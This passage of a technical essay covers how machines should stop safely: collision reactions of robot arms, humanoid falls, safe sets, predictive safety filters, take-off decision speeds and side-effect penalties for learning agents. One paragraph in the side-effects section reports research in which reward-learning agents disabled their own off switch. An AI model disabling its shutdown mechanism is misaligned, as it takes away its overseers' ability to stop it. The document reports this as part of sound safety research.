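They also tested the first three reactions on volunteers who could not see the robot coming. When the robot hit a person's chest at 0.7 m/s, it detected the collision in about 14 milliseconds. Both stopping and yielding kept the force below about 75 newtons and ended contact within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded the 150-newton limit then proposed in the robot standard. At 1.5 m/s against an outstretched arm, the first impact was unavoidable, but both reactions removed the force that followed.

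Stopping looks as good as yielding in these figures, but the volunteers were not trapped. The impact pushed their chests away from the robot, so a gap opened when the robot stopped abruptly. With a table behind the person, there would have been no gap. In the test closest to trapping a person, a robot moving at 0.2 m/s bent the neck of a crash-test dummy. The force on the neck kept growing after the impact when the robot did not detect the collision, but fell when the robot detected it and went limp.

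A later experiment suggests that going limp may not be enough to free a trapped object. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) describes tests on a parallel robot, in which three jointed legs move a single platform. A leg can fold and trap an object between its two links. In clamping tests at 0.05 m/s, the limp robot never fully released the object. The researchers attributed this to effects such as cogging, the slight resistance of a motor's magnets to being turned. When the robot instead moved back along the line of the force, it released the object within 110 milliseconds.

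In ordinary collisions, by contrast, the limp robot was faster. It ended contact 34 milliseconds after it began to react, while the retreating robot took 74. Mohammad and colleagues explain that the retreat started from the position the robot had been aiming for, which was inside the obstacle. In their earlier paper, *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots by Kinetostatic Analysis, Impedance Control* (2023), the robot simply interrupted its motion after detecting contact with a traffic cone. Detection took 9 to 58 milliseconds, and the measured force reached 80 newtons.

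If the best reaction depends on whether someone is trapped, the robot has to distinguish a clamping from a collision. Mohammad and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, and it correctly identified 80% of clampings and 85% of collisions. After a collision the robot only retreats, and after a clamping it also rotates its platform to open the folded leg. A clamping misclassified as a collision still gets a good response, because retreating alone released the object fastest. The opposite error adds a small, unnecessary rotation that could push a leg towards the person.

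A robot that retreats from one person may hit another. *SafePR* (2025) develops the retreat approach further and chooses the movement based on which part of the robot was touched. It also keeps the robot from colliding with itself or entering positions in which it loses control of its platform.

All of these results come from light robots moving at moderate speeds, mostly tested against sleds, dummies and cones. They are good evidence that holding still is the wrong response when a robot has clamped a person, but weak evidence about the best alternative for a two-tonne industrial robot, which may injure someone before it starts to react.

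### Freeing a trapped person

Standards deal with trapped people mostly by making sure that others can free them. ISO 10218-1 has clauses on moving the robot without drive power, on what the robot's instruction handbook must say about this, and on instructions for abnormal and emergency situations. The 2011 edition already required that people be able to move the robot's joints without drive power in an emergency.

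This often means releasing a brake by hand. If the arm is pressing down from above, its shoulder brake is also holding up its weight, so releasing that brake without supporting the arm may drop it onto the trapped hand. The rescuer therefore has to know which joint to release and may need a second person or a hoist. A colleague who has practised might manage it in half a minute, but it will take much longer for someone who first has to find the handbook.

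EU law allows an emergency stop to include some movement. The Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger "safeguard movements" or allow someone to trigger them. Backing a robot arm off by a few centimetres before it locks could count as such a movement.

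### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid robot is more like a drone than a factory arm because it needs power and working software to stay upright. The effect of pressing its emergency stop depends on whether its joints go limp or lock.

If the legs of a hypothetical humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kg go limp and offer no resistance, its hips can fall the 90 cm to the floor in about 0.4 seconds. If its joints lock while it is standing still, it may stay upright. However, with feet that reach 12.5 cm in front of and behind its centre of mass, a steady push of about 60 newtons at chest height is enough to tip it over. If its joints lock in the middle of a step, it will probably fall straight away.

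A locked humanoid that starts with a lean of five degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to topple. If it falls like a rigid rod, its head reaches the floor at

*v* = √(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* the robot's height. This gives about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The fall releases about 500 joules. For comparison, Haddadin and colleagues cite tests in which human heads dropped onto the ground with 50 to 100 joules suffered skull fractures. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person it fell on, but a small child or someone kneeling beside it could be badly hurt.

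The danger zone is at least as wide as the robot is tall, so anyone pressing a button on the robot's body is standing in that zone. A wireless stop or a button on the wall would let that person stand further away. Four-legged robots are less of a problem because their bodies are closer to the ground and they can stand with their joints locked.

A better stop for a humanoid is to crouch or sit down first. Lowering its centre of mass by 40 cm would leave the example robot with about 265 joules to lose in a fall instead of 500. It could do this in 0.8 seconds by accelerating downwards at 2.5 m/s² and then slowing at the same rate. But the robot needs power, balance and working knees throughout, and a failed knee may be the reason for the stop.

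A robot that can't avoid falling can try to spread the impact, for example by putting out a hand or taking a step, but the whole fall takes about a second, which leaves little time to plan. In 2017, Kumar, Ha and Liu trained a neural network to choose which part of a humanoid should touch the ground next, and where and when. It did about as well as a search through the possible movements but ran 50 to 400 times faster. Their aim was to reduce the largest impact on the robot. Protecting bystanders is a different problem, because the fall that does the robot the least damage may injure someone nearby.

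ISO 10218-1 is little help here because it excludes robots that the public can approach, as well as the hazards of mobility when an arm is part of a moving platform. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. That same year, a study group of the engineering association IEEE concluded that humanoids need their own classification, ways to measure stability, and guidance on interaction with people. Measuring stability is particularly relevant to stopping, because a manufacturer can't say when a crouch is safe to attempt without knowing how close the robot is to falling.

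### When the controller is the fault

Retreating and crouching have a serious weakness because they rely on the machine's controller. If the controller has failed, the machine may retreat in the wrong direction or not at all. An emergency stop has to work in this situation, and a plain power cut still can, because it doesn't require working software or a diagnosis of the fault.

False alarms are another reason for an arm to stop rather than retreat. In their experiments, Haddadin and colleagues needed a detector sensitive enough to pick up a person, but not so sensitive that errors in its model of the arm triggered it. They set the threshold at 10% of each joint's maximum torque and later halved it by filtering the signal. After a false alarm, an arm that stops usually loses a few seconds of work, but one that retreats moves suddenly and unexpectedly, perhaps towards someone standing behind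 it.

Manufacturers accept this argument for the worst faults. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop if the safety-related parts of the control system develop a fault, even though the arm may leave its path. The usual compromise is to layer the stops, so that the machine starts with a controlled response and a simpler mechanism takes over if that response fails.

A category 1 stop brakes the robot before cutting power to its motors. On ABB's IRC5 controller, the motors brake the robot and the controller removes their power after about one second, according to the product manual (*Protective stop and emergency stop*). The braking makes the stop gentler, but safety does not have to depend on it. Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of its drive's category 1 stop as "not safety-relevant". If a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is triggered at the same time, it must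 take priority, according to Kollmorgen, another maker of motor drives.

The experimental robots also had layered responses. A light push slowed Haddadin and colleagues' arm or moved it back along its path, and a harder push could make it go limp. If the torque in a joint still exceeded what the arm could bear, a low-level stop took over, as it did in the volunteer tests without a collision reaction. Mohammad and colleagues' robot retreated when it estimated an outside force of 10 newtons. At 40 newtons it went limp, on the assumption that the retreat was making things worse.

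A longer delay before the last layer acts gives the robot more time to end a contact, but it also lets a faulty arm travel further. In one second, a faulty arm moving at 0.25 m/s can travel another 25 cm. A limit of 0.15 seconds would reduce that to about 4 cm and would still have given Mohammad and colleagues' robot time to end every contact in their experiments, since the slowest took 0.13 seconds. A heavier arm would need longer. The timer also has to run on separate hardware from the controller, or one fault could disable both.

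A humanoid could use the same arrangement, crouching first and cutting power if the crouch goes wrong or takes more than about a second. It would then often fall from a lower height, though not if its legs had failed at the start. Cutting power is still hazardous with both machines, because an arm may lock onto a trapped hand and a humanoid may land on someone. Factories can prepare by having workers practise using the arm's brake releases and by keeping people a couple of metres away from a humanoid while it is on its feet.

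## The last moment at which stopping is still possible

The second premise in the case for stopping is that a machine can come to rest from where it is without doing harm. For most moving machines, this is true only up to a certain moment. Once a humanoid has begun to topple, for example, it is too late to crouch, even if its controller and knees work perfectly.

Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is travelling at 30 m/s towards a lorry that has broken down in its lane. It stops in time only if it starts braking when its distance from the lorry, *d*, is greater than *v*²/(2*a*), which is 56.25 metres. If it starts braking 50 metres away, it hits the lorry at 10 m/s (36 km/h). At 30 m/s, the car covers the 6.25 metres between these two braking points in about a fifth of a second.

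### Inevitable collision states

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) gives that name to states from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The state includes speed and direction as well as position, because a parked car two metres from a wall is in no danger. *The region of inevitable collision*, in a robotics textbook, gives the example of a vehicle at the same distance that can't avoid the wall because it is travelling at 100 km/h. The region of inevitable collision grows quickly with speed. With the brakes in the example above, it extends about half a metre from the wall at 10 km/h and 48 metres at 100 km/h.

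Let *K* be the set of permitted states, those in which the machine is not touching anything or breaking any other safety limit. A state *x* in *K* is an inevitable collision state if, for every trajectory *η* the machine can follow from *x*, there is a time *t* at which *η*(*t*) is outside *K*.

A collision becomes unavoidable only when every possible trajectory leads to one. The car that is 50 metres from the lorry may still be able to steer around it. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, estimate the time a car needs to move sideways by a distance *w* as √(2*w*/*a*), where *a* is the sideways acceleration, plus a reaction time. Ignoring the reaction time, moving across a 3.5-metre lane at 8 m/s² takes 0.94 seconds, during which the car travels 28 metres. Between 56 and 28 metres from the lorry, the car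 can no longer stop but can still avoid a collision, provided the next lane is free and the road has enough grip. Below about 15 m/s, the car can brake later than it can swerve.

Braking is still worthwhile in an inevitable collision state because a slower collision does less harm. But a fallback that can only brake must start earlier to avoid a collision than one that can also steer.

### Safe sets

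A safe set is a set of states in which a system can remain indefinitely without breaking its safety limits, given the controls it has. Control engineers call this property control invariance. A set *S* inside the set *K* of permitted states is control invariant if some control law *π* keeps the system's state *x*(*t*) in *S* at every later time *t*, wherever in *S* the system starts. Any permitted state outside the largest safe set is an inevitable collision state.

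For the car and the lorry, if steering is ruled out, the largest safe set contains every combination of distance and speed for which

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*).

Full braking is the control law that keeps the car in this set. While the car brakes, *d* and *v*²/(2*a*) both shrink at the rate *v*, so the margin between them stays the same until the car stops. If the margin was two metres when braking began, the car stops two metres from the lorry.

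The definition does not require the machine to end up at rest. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (Lim, Achermann and colleagues, 2024) uses a holding circle as the safe set for an aircraft that cannot hover. If one lap of a level circle is clear of terrain, every later lap is clear too, so the software only has to check one lap. At 15 m/s and a radius of 66.7 metres, a lap takes 28 seconds. The aircraft can keep circling until a new plan is ready or its energy runs low.

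Lim and colleagues mapped where such circles fit in three parts of the Swiss Alps for an aircraft that must stay between 50 and 120 metres from the terrain. A circle fitted at between 73% and 79% of positions. In the most rugged area, around the Gotthard Pass, the route crossed places where no circle fitted. An aircraft there cannot hold, and the safest action is to continue to the next circle.

They also flew a 5.7 kg aircraft along four planned routes in an alpine valley. It stayed within its height limits, partly by luck. The planned path came within 0.56 metres of the upper limit, and the aircraft strayed from its planned height by as much as 6.69 metres, but the largest error happened to occur where there was plenty of room.

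A car can also be in a safe set while moving. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system that checks a language model's driving decisions. On a highway, its fallback can end with the car following the vehicle in front, using an adaptive cruise controller that has been proved correct. The car then avoids both a collision ahead and a stop in a fast lane.

### Checking for a way out before each step

The largest safe set is usually too hard to compute. Engineers therefore start with a smaller one that they know is safe, such as standstill in a lay-by or a clear holding circle, and add a backup controller, a simple, checked control law that can take the machine there. The machine then repeats the same procedure many times a second:

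1. The normal planner proposes what to do next.
2. The checking software predicts what would happen if the machine followed the proposal for a while and then switched to the backup controller.
3. If the whole predicted path respects the safety limits and ends in the safe set, the machine adopts it as its current plan.
4. If not, the machine continues with the last plan that passed, including its switch to the backup controller.

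Suppose the car approaching the lorry checks its plan every quarter of a second, travelling 7.5 metres between checks. At 64 metres the check passes, because the car will still have 56.5 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop. At 56.5 metres the check fails, because waiting until the next one would leave only 49. The car then follows the plan it adopted at the previous check, which was to brake here, and stops 25 centimetres from the lorry.

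If the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because it only replaces a plan with another that has passed the check. The software also needs to check only a few seconds ahead, because once the machine is in the safe set, it can stay there.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built this idea into a predictive safety filter, a layer between a learning controller and the machine. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that ends in the safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed, so a safe proposal goes through unchanged. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it looks for a shorter one. When the model is accurate, a shorter plan always exists, because the unused part of the previous plan leads to the safe set.

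The filter only has to avoid disaster, which is easier than driving well. The controller it supervises can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

### Fail-safe planning in traffic

Most obstacles on a road move, so Pek and Althoff's method for cars predicts every movement that other road users could legally make over the next few seconds and treats all the space they might occupy as blocked. It then finds the last point on the intended path from which the car could still escape, and plans a fail-safe manoeuvre from there.

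They tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW. In one test, they replaced the normal planner with a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated towards a foam dummy vehicle, then braked and stopped in front of it. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The swerve could start slightly later than braking could, even at only about 12.6 m/s. The earlier calculation assumed a limit of 8 m/s² for both braking and swerving, but the software in this test limited braking to 4 m/s².

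These were staged scenes with one obstacle each. Pek and Althoff also recorded people driving a 17 km route to Munich in afternoon traffic, then checked the drivers' actions with the same software to see how often the method would interrupt normal driving. In the drive with the most interventions, the software found a fail-safe plan in 98.36% of its 6,157 checks and would have intervened in the other 101.

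| Reason for the intervention | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| The sensors' picture of the scene was too uncertain | 18 |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road | 3 |
| The software did not take right-of-way rules into account (unjustified) | 33 |
| The software failed to compute a plan (unjustified) | 14 |
| A car left the mapped area (unjustified) | 7 |

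The 54 unjustified interventions amount to about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%, after which it could have resumed. That is a small disruption in return for the protection, though the cars behind would have had to slow down too. These figures are estimates from recordings, so they don't account for how other drivers would have reacted to the interventions.

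### How late a machine can switch to its backup

A filter that switches to its backup too early can keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. For example, a car's filter might allow each step only if the car could brake safely immediately afterwards. At a level crossing, the car would stop before the rails because going further would mean braking on them. It would never cross, even if no train were due for an hour. A better filter would check whether the car could drive for another three seconds and then brake on the far side.

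Researchers at the University of Michigan developed a scheme called "gatekeeper" that makes this kind of check. It tries many possible times for switching to the backup controller and normally picks the latest that works. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares gatekeeper in simulation with two alternatives. Model predictive shielding tests only one switching time, right after the next step. A backup control barrier function adjusts the controls to keep the machine in states from which the backup would work immediately.

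In one simulation, a robot had to reach the end of a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket in the wall. In the other simulation, a car drove along a clear lane while another vehicle moved in the next lane. The percentages are averages over five trials.

| Method | Hallway: time under the normal controller | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: time under the normal controller |
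|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle came near and never got to the end. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and then went to the goal. On the highway, the other two methods made the car change lanes for no reason.

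The group that developed gatekeeper made this comparison, and the hallway suits gatekeeper's strengths. However, Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the normal controller in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as its search includes the same switching time. If gatekeeper looks only a short way ahead, the two methods behave almost identically.

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applied the scheme to simulated aircraft that could not fly slower than 80% of their top speed, so they could not stop. The aircraft flew in formation past 24 zones in which a weapon could hit them. The safe set was the leader's path, which the planner had already checked, and any follower in trouble joined it. Gatekeeper took 3.61 seconds of computing for the whole flight and kept every aircraft out of the zones.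 A full trajectory optimisation took 302.65 seconds, and some aircraft still entered the zones. The simulation ignored collisions between the aircraft, which is a serious omission if several retreat to the same path at once.

There is less evidence from real machines. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) reports a flight with small quadcopters, but a computer had worked out the paths beforehand because planning on board was too difficult. The flight therefore showed that the drones could follow such paths, but it did not show that they could make the checks in the air. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person raced a car around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the steering and power. The filter slowed the car before the bends and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged one.

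### When the battery sets the deadline

A drone can reach the same kind of deadline while hovering in empty air. Suppose it is 3 km from home, flies at 15 m/s and has enough charge for another 260 seconds. It needs 200 seconds to return and 30 to land, so it can hover for 30 seconds before it must head back. After 40 seconds it may look as safe as it did after 20, but it no longer has enough charge to return and land.

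The rule has the same form as the one for stopping distance. If *E* is the remaining flight time, *d* the distance home and *v* the drone's speed, home is within reach only if

*E* ≥ *d*/*v* + 30.

Flying further out uses up the margin twice as fast as hovering, because each second outward also adds a second to the return. The drone can continue for only 15 seconds, or 225 metres, before it has to turn back. With even a 2 m/s headwind, the return and landing take 261 seconds, so it is already too late to turn back, and the drone would need another fallback, such as landing at a nearer site.

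*Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extended gatekeeper to limited resources of this kind. A plan passes only if the machine can reach a place to renew the resource before the resource runs out. The resource can be something other than energy, such as accurate knowledge of position. In the paper's example, an aircraft without satellite positioning builds up error in its estimated location until it sees a landmark it recognises. It has to turn towards a landmark while it still knows its position well enough to find one.

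An energy reserve may be too small if it covers only the direct route to a charger and leaves nothing for detours. *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (2026) describes an experiment in which four quadcopters fought a simulated fire and had to keep enough charge to reach a charging zone. They broke this rule only when they had to avoid one another, which was presumably the right choice.

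### Take-off speed and orbit insertion

Pilots have long used a similar rule. Before each take-off, an airliner's crew works out a decision speed, V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. It is the highest speed at which they can begin to stop and still be sure of staying on the runway. It is also high enough for the aircraft to continue and climb away if an engine fails. Above V1 the crew normally continues, even with an engine on fire.

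Even a short delay in braking can be dangerous. Suppose an aircraft reaches a V1 of 75 m/s with about 940 metres of runway left, just enough to stop if it decelerates at 3 m/s². If it keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² for one more second before the crew brakes, it will run off the end of the runway at nearly 100 km/h.

The FAA's Takeoff Safety Training Aid, produced with the aviation industry in the early 1990s, estimated that crews reject about one in 3,000 take-offs. They began about three-quarters of these rejections at 80 knots (41 m/s) or less, where stopping is easy, and only about 2% above 120 knots. But in more than half of the accidents and incidents in which an aircraft ran off the end of the runway, the crew had started to stop above V1. By the guide's estimate, crews could have avoided about 55% of these overruns by continuing the take-off. These figures are old but good evidence that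 trained people will choose to stop even when stopping is more dangerous.

V1 works because the crew makes the difficult comparison before the aircraft moves and only has to read a number during the takeoff. It covers the failures its designers considered, mainly the loss of one engine. If the aircraft clearly cannot fly, the crew may have to abort the takeoff above V1 and accept running off the end of the runway.

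Safe mode, a spacecraft's usual response to a serious fault, poses this problem. The spacecraft shuts down equipment it doesn't need, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions. This works well on a long cruise between planets, because there is nothing to hit and the spacecraft can wait for days.

Entering safe mode during orbit insertion could end a mission, because the spacecraft has to fire its engine at the right time to slow down or it flies past the planet. Mission teams therefore suspend or change the automatic safe mode during the burn. When NASA's Cassini reached Saturn in 2004, its burn lasted about 96 minutes and a radio signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody on Earth could have responded to a fault in time. Engineers had programmed the spacecraft to continue the burn after a fault, and to switch to its backup engine if the main one failed.

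In December 2010, the engine of Japan's Akatsuki probe stopped about two and a half minutes into a 12-minute burn at Venus, after a fault had disturbed the spacecraft's orientation. Akatsuki flew past the planet and took five years to return and enter orbit using its smaller thrusters. Suspending safe mode prevents only unnecessary stops, and continuing this burn might not have saved the first attempt, because the fault had also damaged the engine.

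### Wrong models, other people and too much caution

All these methods depend on predictions, which can be wrong. If the road is wet and the car near the lorry can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 56.25. A filter that assumes dry tarmac starts braking at the usual point, and the car hits the lorry at 21 m/s (76 km/h). The proof that the car always has a safe plan holds only if the car can brake as hard as the filter assumes.

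Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive safety filter fail. They add a recovery procedure for when no plan meets all the limits. It allows temporary violations while steering the system back to where the filter works. Their 2018 filter also allows for uncertainty by requiring larger margins from the limits later in the plan. Both methods help with small errors, but neither can restore tyre grip lost on ice.

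Predicting other people is harder still. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. This makes the problem manageable, but people break traffic rules every day. Pek and Althoff's method also ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A plan can therefore pass the check even if the distracted driver from the earlier braking example would hit the car from behind, which could hurt its passengers even though the car would not be to blame.

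If the machine instead allows for everything others might do, it may hardly move. A car could never pass a pedestrian walking on a narrow pavement, because the pedestrian could always step into its side. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues found in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that, in crowds, a collision counts as inevitable from so many states that a robot has to stop and wait too often. They propose estimating the probability of a collision instead and accepting it if it is small, which gives up the guarantee.

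*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learning system behind a perfect safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller. A perfect filter uses the largest safe set and intervenes only when an action would take the machine outside it. But *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most methods of approximating the boundary of this set are either too cautious or give no proper guarantee, and its own method achieves safety for all time in only two special cases.

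Some roboticists settle for a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision becomes unavoidable. This suits a slow robot in a hospital corridor, where people can walk around it and bumping into it while it is stationary does little harm. On a motorway, a car could meet the same guarantee by stopping in the path of a lorry.

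## Doing nothing as a baseline for learning agents

Engineers who build a safety filter have to find a backup controller that works for their machine. Learning agents are programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers who study them often skip the search for a backup and assume that the null action, doing nothing for one time step, is always available and harmless. This is true for a simulated robot standing in an empty square, but not for an agent driving a car.

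### Penalties for side effects

A robot that earns reward for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase, because nobody included vases in its reward. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers add a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract it from the reward at each step:

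total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state).

Here *d* measures how far the world is from a baseline, and *β* sets how much weight that difference gets. The null action in their definition has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Let *s*(*t*, *k*) be the state of the world at time *t* if the agent acts normally for *k* steps and then does nothing. The actual state is *s*(*t*, *t*). The usual baselines are as follows.

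| Baseline | State | Meaning | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | *s*(0, 0) | The world when the agent began | Penalises changes the agent did not cause |
| Inaction | *s*(*t*, 0) | The world if the agent had never acted | Encourages the agent to undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | *s*(*t*, *t* − 1) | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Misses effects that appear later |

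Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show these weaknesses. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. With the starting-state baseline and most measures of *d*, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, the agent often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

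*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which avoids both problems because the agent is penalized for each action only once. However, if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage, so the agent is not penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate several more steps of doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline, and compare the results.

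The measure *d* also varies. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent could reach other states. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility counts both losses and gains in how well the agent could pursue a set of extra goals. These goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to make an agent avoid a side effect in the team's tests.

### The car on a winding road

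Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which the stepwise baseline fails. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a simulation of doing nothing for a few seconds ends in a crash with or without the spill, and the spill barely changes the outcome.

Looking only one step ahead does not solve the problem. In an invented example, the car has reached the last moment at which it can still make a bend. The agent has ten extra goals, such as keeping the seats clean or reaching a nearby town. Each is worth 10 while the car is intact and 1 after a crash. Steering sharply spills the coffee, which cuts the value of the clean-seats goal to 4. The table gives the average penalty per goal.

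| Action | Straight road, either measure | Bend, counting losses only | Bend, counting all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer smoothly | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Steer sharply and spill the coffee | 0.6 | 0 | 8.4 |

On the straight road, the penalty works as its designers intended. On the bend, a penalty for losses does not count spilled coffee. A penalty for all changes is worse, because it penalizes steering smoothly the most, spilling the coffee slightly less, and crashing not at all.

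Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, which averages only 1 on the bend. With their default weight of 0.67, the penalty for steering smoothly is then about 6, while their agents earned a reward of only 1 for finishing a task. This agent therefore does best by driving off the road, unless the task reward includes a penalty for crashing.

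Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize gains as well as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue its goals, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a grid world. With the inaction baseline, most agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. But the formula treats a shutdown and a crash alike, since either one ends the agent's options if it does nothing. Penalizing gains could therefore also discourage a car from avoiding a crash.

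### Choosing a better baseline

Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the null action with something like "following the road", but note that this is hard to define without specifying a particular task. A designer could also train a simple policy to do what normally happens, or use the machine's backup controller.

Suppose the backup controller in the example would take the car round the bend to a lay-by and leave every goal worth 9. If only losses count, the penalty is now 0.5 for spilling the coffee and zero for smooth steering. If all changes count, the penalties are 1.4 and 1.0. Both measures again rank the actions correctly. The drawback is that the agent receives no penalty for doing anything the backup controller would do. For example, if the controller would park across the gates of a fire station, the agent can do the same without penalty.

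*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defends a baseline that may have bad results. On this view, the baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe course of action, and the agent is not responsible for outcomes it did not cause. This makes sense for a robot that enters a restaurant already running without it, but is much less convincing for an agent driving a car, because a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash. The paper leaves the choice of baseline to future work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines attainable utility relative to a designated baseline action.

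Even a well-chosen baseline involves a trade-off. Flo points out in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter that the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to counteract a harmful delayed effect once it has begun. For example, an agent that has set a trolley rolling towards someone would gain nothing from stopping it, and might even be penalised for doing so.

### Halting in unfamiliar situations

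A robot can also use the null action to stop when it is uncertain. Many such robots have a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of each action. There are two common ways to detect that the model may be unreliable.

The robot can measure prediction error by comparing what the model predicted with what its sensors then showed. This detects mistakes directly, but only after the robot has acted. Alternatively, engineers can train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions for a proposed action differ. The predictions tend to be similar in situations like those in the data and to diverge elsewhere, so the robot can get a warning before it moves.

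Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement between the models stayed low until the car hit an obstacle. Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and a filter that used this error steered the car away in time.

Neither signal identifies a safe action. A robot carrying a mug may detect that something is wrong, but it still has to decide whether to hold the mug, put it down or back away. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives putting the mug down as a possible fallback, but only if the robot can reach a suitable surface. The robot needs information beyond the triggering signal to determine whether it can.

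In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy address this by training a separate fallback policy that steers the robot back towards familiar situations. They tested it from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Safety filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
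|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also avoids actions on which the models disagree | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, but with a cruder measure that includes ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter based on disagreement halved the failures. The cruder measure reduced them slightly further, but more than a quarter of the runs never finished.

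Which filter is better depends on how bad an unfinished run is compared with a failure. If an unfinished run is *w* times as bad as a failure, the cruder filter beats the more precise one only when 0.18 + 0.28*w* is less than 0.20 + 0.08*w*, which means *w* must be below 0.1. The cruder filter is better than no filter if *w* is below about 0.85. A stack of blocks does not get worse while a robot arm pauses, so *w* may be close to zero here. It could be much higher for a car that pauses in a motorway lane.

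Cao and Bansal make the assumption explicit when they write that failures are irreversible, whereas unfinished runs "leave the system intact" and let the robot continue towards its goal. When they tested Seo and colleagues' filter on a harder simulated task with a deliberately inaccurate world model, it had the fewest failures of the methods compared, but it intervened so often that the robot stalled. That trade-off is reasonable in their simulation, where an arm moves a globe past a vase, because waiting damages neither object.

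Pausing may also fail to solve the problem that prompted it. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested responses to a stalled robot arm in simulation. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two percentage points. Moving it back to an earlier position raised the rate by 17.9 points in the same 324 pairs of runs, and by 14.9 points over the full 972. On three other tasks, retreating brought no detectable benefit, and on one of them it seemed to spoil runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Their trigger was a lack of progress rather than disagreement between models, but it had the same limitation, because it detected a problem on all four tasks and retreating helped on only one.

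Some designs put stopping first anyway. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose that a robot first try a "safe stop", then back up, replan and call a person. They assume that engineers have checked the stop in advance for every state the robot may operate in, which is a lot to assume for a robot on a staircase, one of the settings they mention. They also recommend reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks as well as how often it collides, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but does no useful work.

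### Waiting for help, or for a decision

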